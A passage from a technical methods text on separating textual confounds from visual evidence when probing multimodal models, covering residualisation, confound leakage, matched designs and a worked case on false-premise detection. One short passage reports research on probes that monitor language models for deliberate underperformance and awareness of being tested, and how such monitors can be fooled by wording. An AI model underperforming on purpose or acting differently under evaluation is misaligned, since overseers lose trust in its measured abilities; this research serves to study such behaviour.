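Suppose that "blue" suggests a false question about shirts but a true one about the sky. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the question contains "blue" and −1 otherwise, and let *x*₂ be 1 for shirts and −1 for the sky. All four combinations are equally common, and the label is the product *x*₁*x*₂. If the model has computed this product, one number in its hidden state equals the label. The product has zero covariance with *x*₁ and with *x*₂, so removing both features leaves that number unchanged, and a linear probe scores 100% on the residual. A linear classifier on the two text features scores only 50%, so the text-only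 baseline also fails to show that the text determines the label.

The remedy is to include text features that reflect combinations of words. Word pairs cover the simplest cases, and the hidden states of a language model cover many more. The researcher can also replace the linear regression that predicts hidden states from text with a more flexible model, such as a random forest, as long as she fits it on different items from the ones she applies it to.

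Linear removal can also leave information that only a nonlinear probe can use. It gives questions with and without "blue" the same average hidden state, but not the same spread. Suppose one number in the residual has mean 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for questions with "blue" and 3 for the others. A logistic probe learns nothing from this number. A small neural network can learn that values far from zero, in either direction, usually belong to questions without "blue", and so tell the groups apart with 74% accuracy. This is how a neural network could still recover gender from the word vectors of Ravfogel and colleagues after 35 projections. A linear probe is therefore the safer choice after linear removal.

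### Visual information that overlaps with the wording

Residualisation can also remove too much. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, give the example of predicting a person's gender from a brain scan. Men's brains are larger on average, so a classifier may succeed using brain size alone, without using local differences in anatomy. They call the information about gender that is unrelated to brain size the true signal, and the information that overlaps with brain size the confounded signal. Regressing out brain size removes all of the confounded signal, including anatomical differences that only correlate with size.

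For probes, the confounded signal includes visual information that correlates with the wording, such as the yellow in the earlier banana example. No statistical method can separate this information from the text's contribution using the same data, because the two vary together.

Methods that depend on a trained predictor of the text have a further weakness, which Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) analyse in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They study a classifier for a main task and a concept to be removed from its input vectors. In probing, the main task corresponds to the label and the concept to the text. They make the conditions as favourable as possible by assuming that separate numbers in the vector hold the concept and the main-task information, and that the concept's numbers predict it perfectly.

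They prove that even then, a linear classifier for the concept can put weight on the main-task numbers if it maximises the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the closest training items. If the main-task numbers also separate those closest items, using them widens the margin without improving accuracy. The classifier's direction then partly depends on the main-task numbers, and projecting it out mixes concept and main-task information, as in the earlier two-cue example. Further projections can't undo the mixing.

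Kumar and colleagues tested this by applying iterative null-space projection to a main-task classifier that did not use the concept, because they had trained it on items that all had the same value of the concept. Removing the concept should leave such a classifier unchanged. In one dataset, the task was to detect number words in a sentence, and the concept was the sentence's length. Accuracy fell to 50% as the projections continued, and it fell faster when the task and concept labels agreed more often. The same happened when the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept was the presence of negation words, except when the two labels were uncorrelated. With tweets, removing the author's gender or race reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks to below 60% when the labels were correlated.

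Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. In the number-word task, with labels that agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. This was a larger shift than before the removal, so the method had made the classifier depend more on the concept it was meant to remove.

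These results concern null-space projection and a related adversarial method. LEACE subtracts along covariances and so avoids the slanted projection, but it still removes any information the image and text share. With all of these methods, the drop in accuracy after removal does not measure how much of the original accuracy came from the text, because some of the lost accuracy may have come from the image.

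Dropping items until the text no longer predicts the label can inflate probe accuracy. Snoek and colleagues tried the equivalent with brain scans, selecting people so that brain size no longer differed between men and women. Accuracy was then too high, because the selection tended to discard people who were hard to classify. Writing the items to be balanced from the start avoids this selection.

### Results below chance and results too good to be true

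The way the removal is fitted can distort accuracy in either direction. When Snoek and colleagues regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before cross-validation, accuracy at predicting gender fell significantly below chance in some scenarios. Fitting on all items ties the folds together, so a chance association in the training folds tends to reverse in the test fold. The bias disappeared when they fitted the regression within each training fold. Fitting within folds has since become common practice, for example in the brain-imaging study *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*.

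However, fitting within folds does not prevent every error. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, fitted everything on the training items and still found that removing a confound could put information about it into the data. To get the largest possible effect, they used the label itself as the confound. In one test, a small decision tree, which classifies items through a series of cut-offs, predicted whether bank customers would take out a savings product. Its AUROC was 0.75 on the original features. Removing all linear association with the label should have made the features useless, but the AUROC rose to 0.98. When they first shuffled every feature across customers, so that the features contained no real information, removing the confound still raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.99.

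For example, suppose a yes/no feature equals 1 for 60% of the items with label 1 and for 50% of the items with label 0. The regression subtracts 0.6 from the feature's value in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

| | Feature was 0 | Feature was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Label 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both groups now average zero, so a logistic regression learns nothing. But each of the four values occurs with only one label, so a decision tree with three cut-offs classifies every item correctly. Continuous features can also leak if their distributions are skewed or have several peaks.

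Across ten benchmark datasets, removing the label this way improved random forests on seven, decision trees on eight and small neural networks on seven. Logistic regression got worse, as expected. The leak also grew with the number of features. After the removal, a random forest explained 23% of the variance of an unrelated target using 100 skewed random features, but none using 100 normally distributed ones.

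Weaker confounds can leak too. Hamdan and colleagues predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. Removing depression scores, which correlate with the diagnosis, from the features raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.91. With shuffled features, the AUROC after removal was still 0.84, so most of the apparent success came from depression scores leaking into the features.

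In probing, this leak would carry text information back into the residual. It can occur only when the removal method uses each test item's text features, so it affects regression residuals but not LEACE or null-space projection. The risk is greatest for neural-network probes on regression residuals, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions. Linear probes are safer, although Hamdan and colleagues do not rule out leakage with them.

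Better results after removal are a reason to look for a leak, but they don't prove one. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after sex, age and education were removed, and attributes this to leakage. Removing a confound can also improve results legitimately, if the confound was adding noise that hid the signal. The shuffling test helps distinguish the two. The researcher shuffles the values of each hidden-state dimension across items, applies the removal and trains the probe. Accuracy above the majority rate then indicates a leak. A pass is less informative, because shuffling can destroy the distributions that cause the leak. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' own simulations, the test missed a leak they had built in.

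### More dimensions than training items

Probing studies often have fewer items than the hidden state has dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues use 1,000 visual questions, so four-fold cross-validation leaves 750 to train a probe. Their hidden states have up to 3,584 dimensions, and the sentence embeddings have 384.

With these sizes, an unpenalised regression from hidden states to text features can match the training items exactly, even if the questions are shuffled first. The directions it finds therefore partly reflect chance, so projecting them out deletes unrelated content and leaves some of the text information in new hidden states. A ridge penalty reduces the problem by an amount that depends on the penalty's strength. LEACE has a related problem because its formula uses the inverse of a covariance matrix. When there are more dimensions than items, that inverse doesn't exist and the researcher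 has to use an approximation.

The regression residual goes the other way, from text to hidden states, and its errors are easy to calculate. Take a number in the hidden state that has nothing to do with the text and has variance 1. With *p* = 384 normally distributed text features and *n* = 750 training items, least squares attributes this share of its training variance to the text by chance:

$$\frac{p}{n-1} = \frac{384}{749} \approx 0.51$$

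On new items, the fitted weights predict nothing, so subtracting their prediction adds noise with an expected variance of

$$\frac{p}{n-p-2} = \frac{384}{364} \approx 1.05$$

The residual's variance is therefore about 0.49 on the training items and 2.05 on the test items, and half of the test variance is an arbitrary mixture of text features. A probe trained on the training residuals will usually do worse on the test residuals than it should.

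The researcher can choose a ridge penalty by how well the regression predicts new items. She can also compress the hidden states and text features with principal component analysis, but this keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most and may discard a small but reliable mismatch signal. Fitting the regression on more data is better where possible. This requires questions, clips and hidden states but no labels, so she can use additional questions of the same kind about clips outside the test set.

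### Four checks on the removal

Probe accuracy can drop even if some text information remains, so the removal has to be tested separately. The procedure Nguyen and colleagues describe compares the residualised probe with text baselines but doesn't include the following checks.

To check that residualisation has removed the text features, the researcher tries to predict each one from the residualised hidden states. She does the same for the score of her best text-only classifier, because an average over hundreds of features can hide the one combination that matters for the label. The explained variance on new items should be about zero. If it isn't, she can add the classifier's score to the text features and repeat the removal.

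This check needs three separate groups of clips: one to fit the removal, one to train the text predictor and one to score it. A linear text predictor learns nothing from the clips used to fit the regression residual or LEACE, so training it on them would make the removal pass automatically. If the label probe is a neural network, the text predictor should be one too.

**Researchers can check the removal by running the pipeline without the image.** The hidden states then depend only on the text, so when the same removal and the same probe are fitted to them, accuracy should fall to the majority rate. With 1,000 independent test items and a balanced label, chance accuracy will be between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases. Clearly higher accuracy means that some text information survived the removal, either because the features missed it or because its effect was not linear.

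If the residualised probe scores 68% with the video and 60% without it, and the majority rate is 50%, residualisation has failed to remove all the text information. The 8-point difference between the two scores is then a better guide to the video's contribution than the 18-point margin over the majority rate. It is worth repeating the check with random clips in place of the original video, because leaving the video out changes how the model processes the question.

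If deleting 384 text-related dimensions lowers probe accuracy by 4 points, the researcher needs to compare that drop with the drop from deleting 384 random dimensions. In a hidden state with 3,584 dimensions, 384 random ones contain about 11% of the variance on average, but the text-related ones may contain much more. A fairer comparison therefore matches the amount of variance removed as well as the number of dimensions.

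Another version keeps the procedure but shuffles the text features across questions before fitting. Shuffling leaves nothing to remove, so any loss of accuracy comes from fitting with limited data. This is especially useful when there are more dimensions than items.

**One check is to plant cues whose origin is known.** The researcher adds two small signals to the hidden states along random directions, scaled so that a probe detects each about as well as it detects the real label. One signal depends on the wording, for example on whether a question mentions a colour before a person. The other is set by a coin flip for each clip, so no text feature can predict it. After residualisation, a probe for the text cue should score at the majority rate, and a probe for the clip cue should score about as well as before.

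The text cue should not be directly among the removed features, since a word with its own entry in the word counts is too easy a test. To measure the loss of shared information, the researcher can also plant a clip cue that correlates with the wording. If both cues are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, a probe should correctly tell whether the clip cue is positive about 79.5% of the time after complete removal, as in the earlier example. A much lower score means the procedure deletes more than the overlap.

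Kumar and colleagues propose a similar test without planted signals. A removal method should not make a classifier that ignores the concept start using it. For a multimodal model, the researcher could train a probe for a property of the clip unrelated to the wording, such as brightness, then remove the text from the hidden state without changing the probe's weights. If the probe's predictions begin to vary with the wording of the question, the removal has mixed text into the visual part of the hidden state.

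## Matched controls: the same text with different evidence

Subtraction, conditional probing and residualisation all correct for the text after the researcher has collected her data. She can instead build the data so that the text carries no information about the label, by pairing each question with one clip that makes its premise true and one that makes it false. Even cues in the wording that nobody has thought of then can't predict the label, so she doesn't need a list of text features.

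### Why text alone scores 50%

Suppose a text-only predictor answers "false" to the text *t* with probability *q(t)*. It receives the same input whichever clip accompanies the text, so this probability is the same for both items. The answer "false" is correct for one of them and "true" for the other, which gives an expected accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - q(t)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

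The 50% limit on text-only accuracy holds for every text and therefore for the whole dataset, whether the classifier is a word counter or a large language model. A probe that scores clearly above 50% must therefore be using the clip.

The proof requires every text to have both clips. The second version of VQA did not meet this requirement because annotators couldn't find a suitable second photograph for every question. "Text" must include everything the model receives apart from the clip, such as the instructions and the order of the answer options. The proof also assumes that the predictor has not learned from the other item in the pair, which depends on how the researcher splits the data.

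### From twin questions to four cells

Twin questions instead keep the clip the same and change one detail in the text, which makes the second question false. The same proof, with text and clip swapped, shows that a video-only predictor scores 50%. The wording can still predict the label, which is why word counts did so well on the maroon and blue shirt questions and others like them.

If one question is paired with two clips, a probe may still tell true from false using the video alone. Suppose the researcher makes each false clip by recolouring the shirt with editing software. If the software leaves traces, the probe can detect the edited clips without any comparison between the clip and the question.

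A four-cell design fixes both problems. The researcher takes the original clip and a copy edited to make the shirt blue, and asks both questions about both clips. Each question's premise is then true of one clip and false of the other, so traces of editing and the word "blue" each occur equally often with true and false premises.

| Design | Text alone | Clip alone |
|---|---|---|
| One question, two clips | 50% | can exceed 50% |
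| One clip, two questions (twins) | can exceed 50% | 50% |
| Two questions, two clips (four cells) | 50% | 50% |

Editing is laborious, and someone has to check all four cells because another man in the background might already be wearing a blue shirt. An easier version swaps the questions of two unrelated clips, so that each question's premise is true of its own clip and false of the other. But the false premise then usually conflicts with almost everything on screen, so a probe may succeed because the model represents the overall mismatch between question and scene, even if it doesn't represent the shirt.

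Editing an irrelevant detail provides a further check. If the researcher recolours the doorway instead of the shirt, neither label changes, so the probe's output should hardly change. If it changes as much as it did for the shirt, the probe is responding to the edit itself or to colours in general.

### Image pairs and group scores

Several benchmarks for multimodal models use four cells. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. A model scores all four combinations. It passes the group test if the right caption scores higher for each image and the right image scores higher for each caption, so the two correct combinations must get the two highest scores. There are six ways to choose two combinations out of four, so random scores pass 1/6 of the time. A text-only model never passes, because it ranks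 the same caption higher for both images.

*NaturalBench* (2024) groups two questions with two natural photographs, chosen so that each question has a different answer for each photograph. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random gets all four answers right in 1/16 of the groups (6.25%), and a model that always answers "yes" never does.

Matched controls can also use speech in place of text. *Learning English with Peppa Pig* (2022) trains a model on a children's cartoon and tests it on pairs of clips whose transcripts differ in one word, such as "Peppa loves jumping" and "George loves jumping". In each of two trials, the model receives one of the spoken phrases and has to pick the matching video. Both trials use the same two videos, so a model that always picks the video with Peppa is right in one trial and wrong in the other.

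Blank images and images shuffled between items help estimate how well the text alone predicts the label, but they leave the textual cue in the dataset. Swapping an image balances the text across labels only if the researcher chooses the new image to reverse the label.

Group scores are useful for probes too, because accuracy on single items doesn't show how often the clip changes the probe's answer. When two items have the same text and opposite labels, a text-only predictor gives both the same answer, so it always gets exactly one right. Random guessing gets both right 25% of the time. A probe with 60% accuracy on single items can get both right in anywhere from 20% to 60% of pairs. At 20%, it gives the same answer to both clips in the other 80% of pairs.

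Four-cell groups also need such a score because a classifier that only adds a text score to a clip score can get three of the four cells right, though, as shown earlier, not all four. For example, it could answer "true" only when the maroon question comes with the original clip, and so reach 75% accuracy on single items without comparing the word with the shirt. Logistic regression wouldn't normally find this rule, since neither input predicts the label on its own, but counting a group only when all four answers are right ensures that the rule gets no credit.

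Requiring both answers to be right can also be too strict. If the wording pushes both of a probe's scores past the cut-off, the probe fails the pair even if it gives the false item a higher score. The researcher can also report how often the probe ranks the two items correctly. Anything the text adds equally to both scores cancels in this comparison, and random guessing gets 50%.

### How matched pairs produce accuracy below chance

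Balance across the whole dataset doesn't guarantee balance within the training folds. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *The Same Analysis Approach* with an imaginary brain-scanning experiment. Each of four runs contains one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The conditions have no effect, but the first trial in a run always gives a reading of 10 and the second a reading of 20. The experimenter balances the order, so A comes first in two runs and B in the other two.

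| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Reading for B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a *t*-test correctly finds no difference. Suppose the experimenter trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth. Without run 1, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the classifier associates high readings with A. In run 1, A has the low reading, so the classifier gets both trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%. If the experimenter held out one run of each order instead, the training data would stay balanced and the classifier would have nothing to learn.

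Splitting a matched pair between the training and test sets has the same effect, as it can with twin questions. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a case with a text-only model. Its items come in nearly identical pairs, in which the supplied passage conflicts with what the model has memorised in one item but not the other. A probe at layer 8 scored 24.4% with a random split, but 56% when both items in a pair stayed on the same side. The random split is also misleading for choosing a layer, because it lowers the scores of layers that make it easy to recognise the other item in the pair.

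Keeping complete pairs or groups together fixes this and balances every training set exactly. As a general check, Görgen and colleagues recommend running the full analysis on variables that should have no effect. In their example, a *t*-test on reaction times that depended only on trial order would have found nothing, giving false reassurance, because the problem arises only with cross-validation. For a probe, the equivalent check is to train the same kind of classifier on text features alone, with the same folds. Accuracy far below 50% suggests that the split has separated some pairs.

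### Balancing by statistics when pairs are impossible

When a model writes its own description of a photograph, the researcher can't choose the words or pair the same description with a second image. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *HaloProbe* when they tried to detect hallucinated objects, which a model mentions but which aren't in the photograph. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 photographs and checked each object it mentioned against the photograph's annotations.

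Two properties of the text predict whether an object is hallucinated. Hallucinated objects tend to come later in a description, and the model is less likely to mention them again. Position also distorts a popular internal signal, the model's attention to the image as it produces a word. On average, this attention is higher for correct objects, but at most positions it is as high or higher for hallucinated ones.

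This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Some invented numbers show how it arises:

| | Attention, early words | Attention, late words | Share of words that are early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 30% | 0.18 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention in both columns. Their overall average is lower only because most of them come late in the text, when attention to the image has dropped for every word. Whether the model is mentioning an object for the first time has a similar effect. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappears.

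Zohrabi and colleagues therefore balanced the training data. For each combination of position and repetition, a researcher can repeat examples of the rarer class until correct and hallucinated objects are equally common. Position and repetition then reveal nothing about the label by themselves. The main classifier, a small neural network, learned from these balanced data, using attention, the model's confidence in its next word, and the same text properties. It estimates a probability *f* that the object is correct. A second network, trained on the original data with only position and repetition as inputs, gives a probability *g*. The two combine as follows:

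$$p = \frac{f\,g}{f\,g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If the internal signals suggest a hallucination (*f* = 0.3) but objects at that position are nearly always correct (*g* = 0.9), the combined probability that the object is correct is 0.79. Using both sources makes sense for detection. A researcher can look at *f* separately to find out what the internal signals add.

The next table shows how well the method worked with different features. Zohrabi and colleagues replaced the missing features with random noise.

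| Features | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 0.501 |
| Position, repetition and first mention | 83.9 | 0.817 |
| Attention and confidence | 88.1 | 0.921 |
| All | 90.0 | 0.935 |

The AUROC of the text properties shows that they rank objects well without any internal signals. They look useless by accuracy because about 85% of the mentioned objects are correct, so labelling every object correct is already about 85% accurate. The detector beats the text properties by 0.118, much less than it beats chance. The row for attention and confidence doesn't isolate visual information either, because attention declines with position and so carries some information about position.

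The main classifier, trained on the original data, had an accuracy of 89.8% on ordinary test data and 72.5% on test data balanced by position. Much of this drop comes from the changed class sizes, since always answering "correct" would be right only half the time on the balanced data. The AUROC fell only from 0.922 to 0.876. Training on balanced data raised accuracy on the balanced test to 77.6% but left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.877.

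In a harder test, Zohrabi and colleagues reversed the usual pattern by taking hallucinated objects from positions 10 to 30 and correct ones from positions 110 to 130. The full method averaged 62.3% on these items, while a classifier trained in the ordinary way averaged 52.7%, close to chance.

Like residualisation, statistical balancing covers only the properties the researcher lists. For instance, Zohrabi and colleagues did not balance the name of the object. If a model often invents chairs next to tables, the word "chair" predicts a hallucination at any position. A matched pair would balance the name and everything else in the text.

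### Removing the text instead of the image

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, reversed the no-image control by keeping the image and removing the question. When they included the question, they placed it before the image so that the image tokens' hidden states could depend on it. Their synthetic images contained three coloured shapes, and a typical question was "What shapes are above the green square?" A linear probe on one shape's tokens then predicted whether the question was about that shape.

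With the question present, the probe's accuracy started near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. Song and colleagues then trained new probes on the same images and labels, but removed the question or replaced it with a description of either all three shapes or three shapes that weren't in the image. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. So neither the image alone nor a description of the shapes revealed which shape mattered.

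This control rules out shortcuts in the image but not in the text. The design of the spatial task rules out most text shortcuts, because each question applies to one shape that is the answer and one that isn't, with the same wording for both. One possible shortcut remains, because a shape near the top of the image is more likely to be "above" something. The relation in the question and the token's position could therefore together hint at the answer without any information about the shapes. Running the model with a blank image would show how much this contributes.

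A related problem arises when researchers use probes to monitor the behaviour of text-only models. A probe that seems to detect deliberate underperformance may only be detecting the instruction to underperform. In *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025) found that removing textual evidence of the monitored behaviour lowered the AUROC of such probes by 10 to 30 points, depending on the setting.

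*PRISM* (2026) re-examined a probe by Abdelnabi and Salem that detects whether a model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested. The probe reportedly scored 95.1%, but a word-count classifier scored 96.5% on the same sentences, relying most on "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". When *PRISM* removed duplicates and kept the real and hypothetical versions of each prompt on the same side of the train-test split, the classifier still scored 96.0%. The probe's accuracy is therefore no longer evidence that the model internally represents being tested, though the model may still do so.

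*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* applied a two-by-two design to the same subject. Test questions usually have a distinctive format, so a probe may detect that format instead of the model's awareness of being tested. The design partly separated the two, and linear probes mostly responded to the format and failed to generalise across free-form prompts.

### Control tasks with random labels

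Researchers also often report control tasks, which sound similar to matched controls but test something different. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know whether a probe finds a property in the hidden states or learns the task itself. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags. "Table" might get the adverb tag and keep it in every sentence. The tags don't depend on any linguistic property, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag.

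Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo above its input.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network gains 0.1 points on the real task, but it can also learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the hidden states than the linear probe's.

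Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from easier access to the identity of each word.

The interpretation of control accuracy is disputed. It depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the hidden states, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared GPT-2, an early language model, with a copy that had random weights. Accuracy on random tags was 48.8% with the trained model and 35.8% with the copy for a linear probe, and 69.6% and 45.7% for a neural-network probe. If control accuracy measured only the capacity to memorise, the two models should have given similar results. A difference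 in selectivity between two models or layers may therefore reflect how easily the probe can identify words, instead of its capacity.

*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) applied random labels to vision-language models. The researchers trained five versions of a model that produces several intermediate vectors between processing an image and answering. They used linear probes to predict the correct answer, A to D, for 191 visual questions. At the hidden state that produces the answer, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 69.1%, and selectivity was above 25 points for every version. At the last intermediate vector, accuracy was between 32.5% and 41.9%, and selectivity was below 10 points.

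However, Zhang and colleagues gave each question its own random letter. Hewitt and Liang's probe could reuse a memorised tag when the same word appeared in a new sentence, but memorising the letter for one question doesn't help with another. Even a very flexible probe should therefore score close to chance on held-back questions, which makes this version of selectivity little more than accuracy minus chance. Chance is also a lenient baseline here, because always answering A would be correct for 71 of the 191 questions, a majority rate of 37.2%.

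Neither version tests whether the real label can be predicted from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on the average hidden state of the question tokens, and it scored between 43.9% and 62.2%. Those hidden states can contain information from the image as well as the wording, so this probe is not a text-only baseline.

Random labels break the link between the wording and the label, so they remove the cue the researcher is worried about. With a random label for each film-clip question, the word-count classifier's accuracy should fall from 73.4% to 50%. Its selectivity would then be 23.4 points, even though it had no access to the clips.

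## A worked case: false premises about film clips

The questions about maroon and blue shirts come from Nguyen and colleagues' study of omnimodal models, which process video, sound and text together. The researchers claim that these models internally detect when a question's premise contradicts the film, but rarely act on this when they answer. The answers show how often a model objects to a false premise, but the claim about detection rests on probes, so it depends on how well the study separates the film from the wording of the questions.

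### Four questions about each clip

The 500 clips are one to five minutes long and come from two YouTube channels and an existing research collection. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote the questions from AI-generated descriptions of both picture and sound. For each clip, it wrote two questions about something visible and two about something audible, with one true and one false premise in each pair, for a total of 2,000 questions.

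Every question has six answer options. A to D are possible answers, E is for an incorrect visual detail in the question, and F is for an incorrect audio detail. When the premise is false, the correct option is E or F, depending on which detail is wrong, but choosing either counts as rejecting the premise.

The team checked all 2,000 items against the clips, re-examined the 198 that failed an initial review and rewrote 63. This makes the labels fairly trustworthy but doesn't remove cues from the wording, and the published examples contain several. The three visual swaps printed in the paper turn a maroon shirt, a yellow hard hat and a brown jacket blue. The instructions to Qwen3.5-27B included an example in which a red jacket becomes blue, so the model may have copied it. One false audio question only adds "in a loud and angry tone" to its true counterpart, which makes it longer. Another mentions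 synthesised electronic music "reminiscent of 1950s jazz club", a combination a language model could rate as implausible without the soundtrack.

### What the models answered

Nguyen and colleagues gave each model 50 frames and the full soundtrack. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the options in their usual order. The first eight models are open, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is a proprietary model from Google.

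| Model | True premise, visual | True premise, audio | False premise, visual | False premise, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0 | 71.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8 | 69.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
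| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

Seven of the open models almost never reject a false premise. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro reject false premises much more often, but they also reject many true ones, which lowers their scores on the ordinary questions.

The order of the options explains part of this. When the team shuffled them, Video-SALMONN-2's score on false audio premises rose from 0% to 15.9%, and Qwen3-Omni's score on false visual premises fell from 72.8% to 43.5%. Even so, none of the other seven open models correctly rejected more than 16% of the false premises of either kind.

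These percentages are not directly comparable with probe accuracy, because a model that never rejects a premise scores 0% on false premises, while a probe that always predicts "true" scores 50% on balanced data. A different prompt gives a fairer comparison. It asks the model whether the description in the question is accurate and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer. Averaged over the four kinds of question, the eight open models were right between 50.0% and 58.1% of the time, and seven of them scored below 54%, little better than guessing. A word-count classifier without the film scores over 70%.

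Asking a model to reason step by step changed how often it rejected premises more than how well it distinguished false premises from true ones. Qwen2.5-Omni's score on false visual premises rose from 16.0% to 39.4%, but its score on true ones fell from 64.4% to 9.4%.

The output still weakly reflects the difference between false and true premises. In the seven models that rarely reject, the correct rejection option was the second choice for 23.0% of the questions with false premises, while the same option was the second choice for 15.2% of the matched questions with true premises.

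### Two setups for the probe

For every question, the team recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token at each layer. They trained logistic probes with four-fold cross-validation, keeping all four questions about a clip in the same fold, and reported the layer with the highest average accuracy.

The headline accuracies, which reach 86.0% for visual premises, come from unequal classes. The probe has to separate the 500 questions with a false visual premise from all 1,000 questions with a true premise, half of which are about sound. Always predicting "true" would score 66.7%. The audio questions also make the task easier, because their wording gives them away. With Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe restricted to visual questions is 79.4% accurate. If the headline probe did equally well on those and also recognised every audio question, its accuracy would be

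$$\frac{2 \times 79.4 + 100}{3} = 86.3\%$$

which is close to the reported 86.0%.

The residualised results use equal classes, with 500 true and 500 false premises of the same kind and a majority rate of 50%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the headline task is easier, but they put the two setups side by side in their main table. In that table, Qwen3-Omni's visual score appears to rise from 76.5% to 79.8% when the text is removed, but it falls from 83.4% to 79.8% when both scores use equal classes. The model's headline audio score of 64.9% is below the headline task's majority rate.

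The paper doesn't specify which setup the text baselines used, but their scores suggest equal classes. With unequal classes, a classifier can score 66.7% by always predicting "true". The embedding baseline scores only 57.3% on audio, even though sentence embeddings should easily separate questions about sights from questions about sounds. This isn't conclusive, since Qwen3-Omni's probe also fell below 66.7% and the embedding baseline's visual score of 66.8% almost exactly matches that majority rate. The team's code should show which setup they used.

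If the word-count baseline used unequal classes and recognised every audio question, it would have needed only 60.1% accuracy on visual questions to reach its overall 73.4%. The visual margins below would then be about 13 points too small. The rest of this section assumes equal classes.

### Residualised accuracy beside the text baselines

The team removed the text information with the single null-space projection described earlier. They fitted a ridge regression on the training folds to predict each question's 384-dimensional sentence embedding from its hidden state. Removing the directions the regression used leaves at least 3,200 of the 3,584 dimensions in an OLA hidden state. The team then trained and scored a new logistic probe on what was left.

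The table gives all the accuracies in percent. "Raw" is the probe with equal classes before the text removal.

| Predictor | Visual, headline | Visual, raw | Visual, residualised | Audio, headline | Audio, raw | Audio, residualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 84.0 | 82.8 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 69.6 | 67.7 |
| OmniVinci | 84.4 | 80.4 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 86.0 | 79.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
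| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 83.2 | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 84.4 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 76.5 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 65.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF), text only | – | 73.4 | – | – | 71.4 | – |
| Sentence embeddings, text only | – | 66.8 | – | – | 57.3 | – |

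Baichuan-Omni-1.5 is an anomaly discussed below. For the other seven models, these are the margins over word counts, the stronger text baseline:

| Model | Visual, raw | Visual, residualised | Audio, raw | Audio, residualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | +9.4 | +5.6 | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| OmniVinci | +7.0 | +5.5 | −1.3 | −5.3 |
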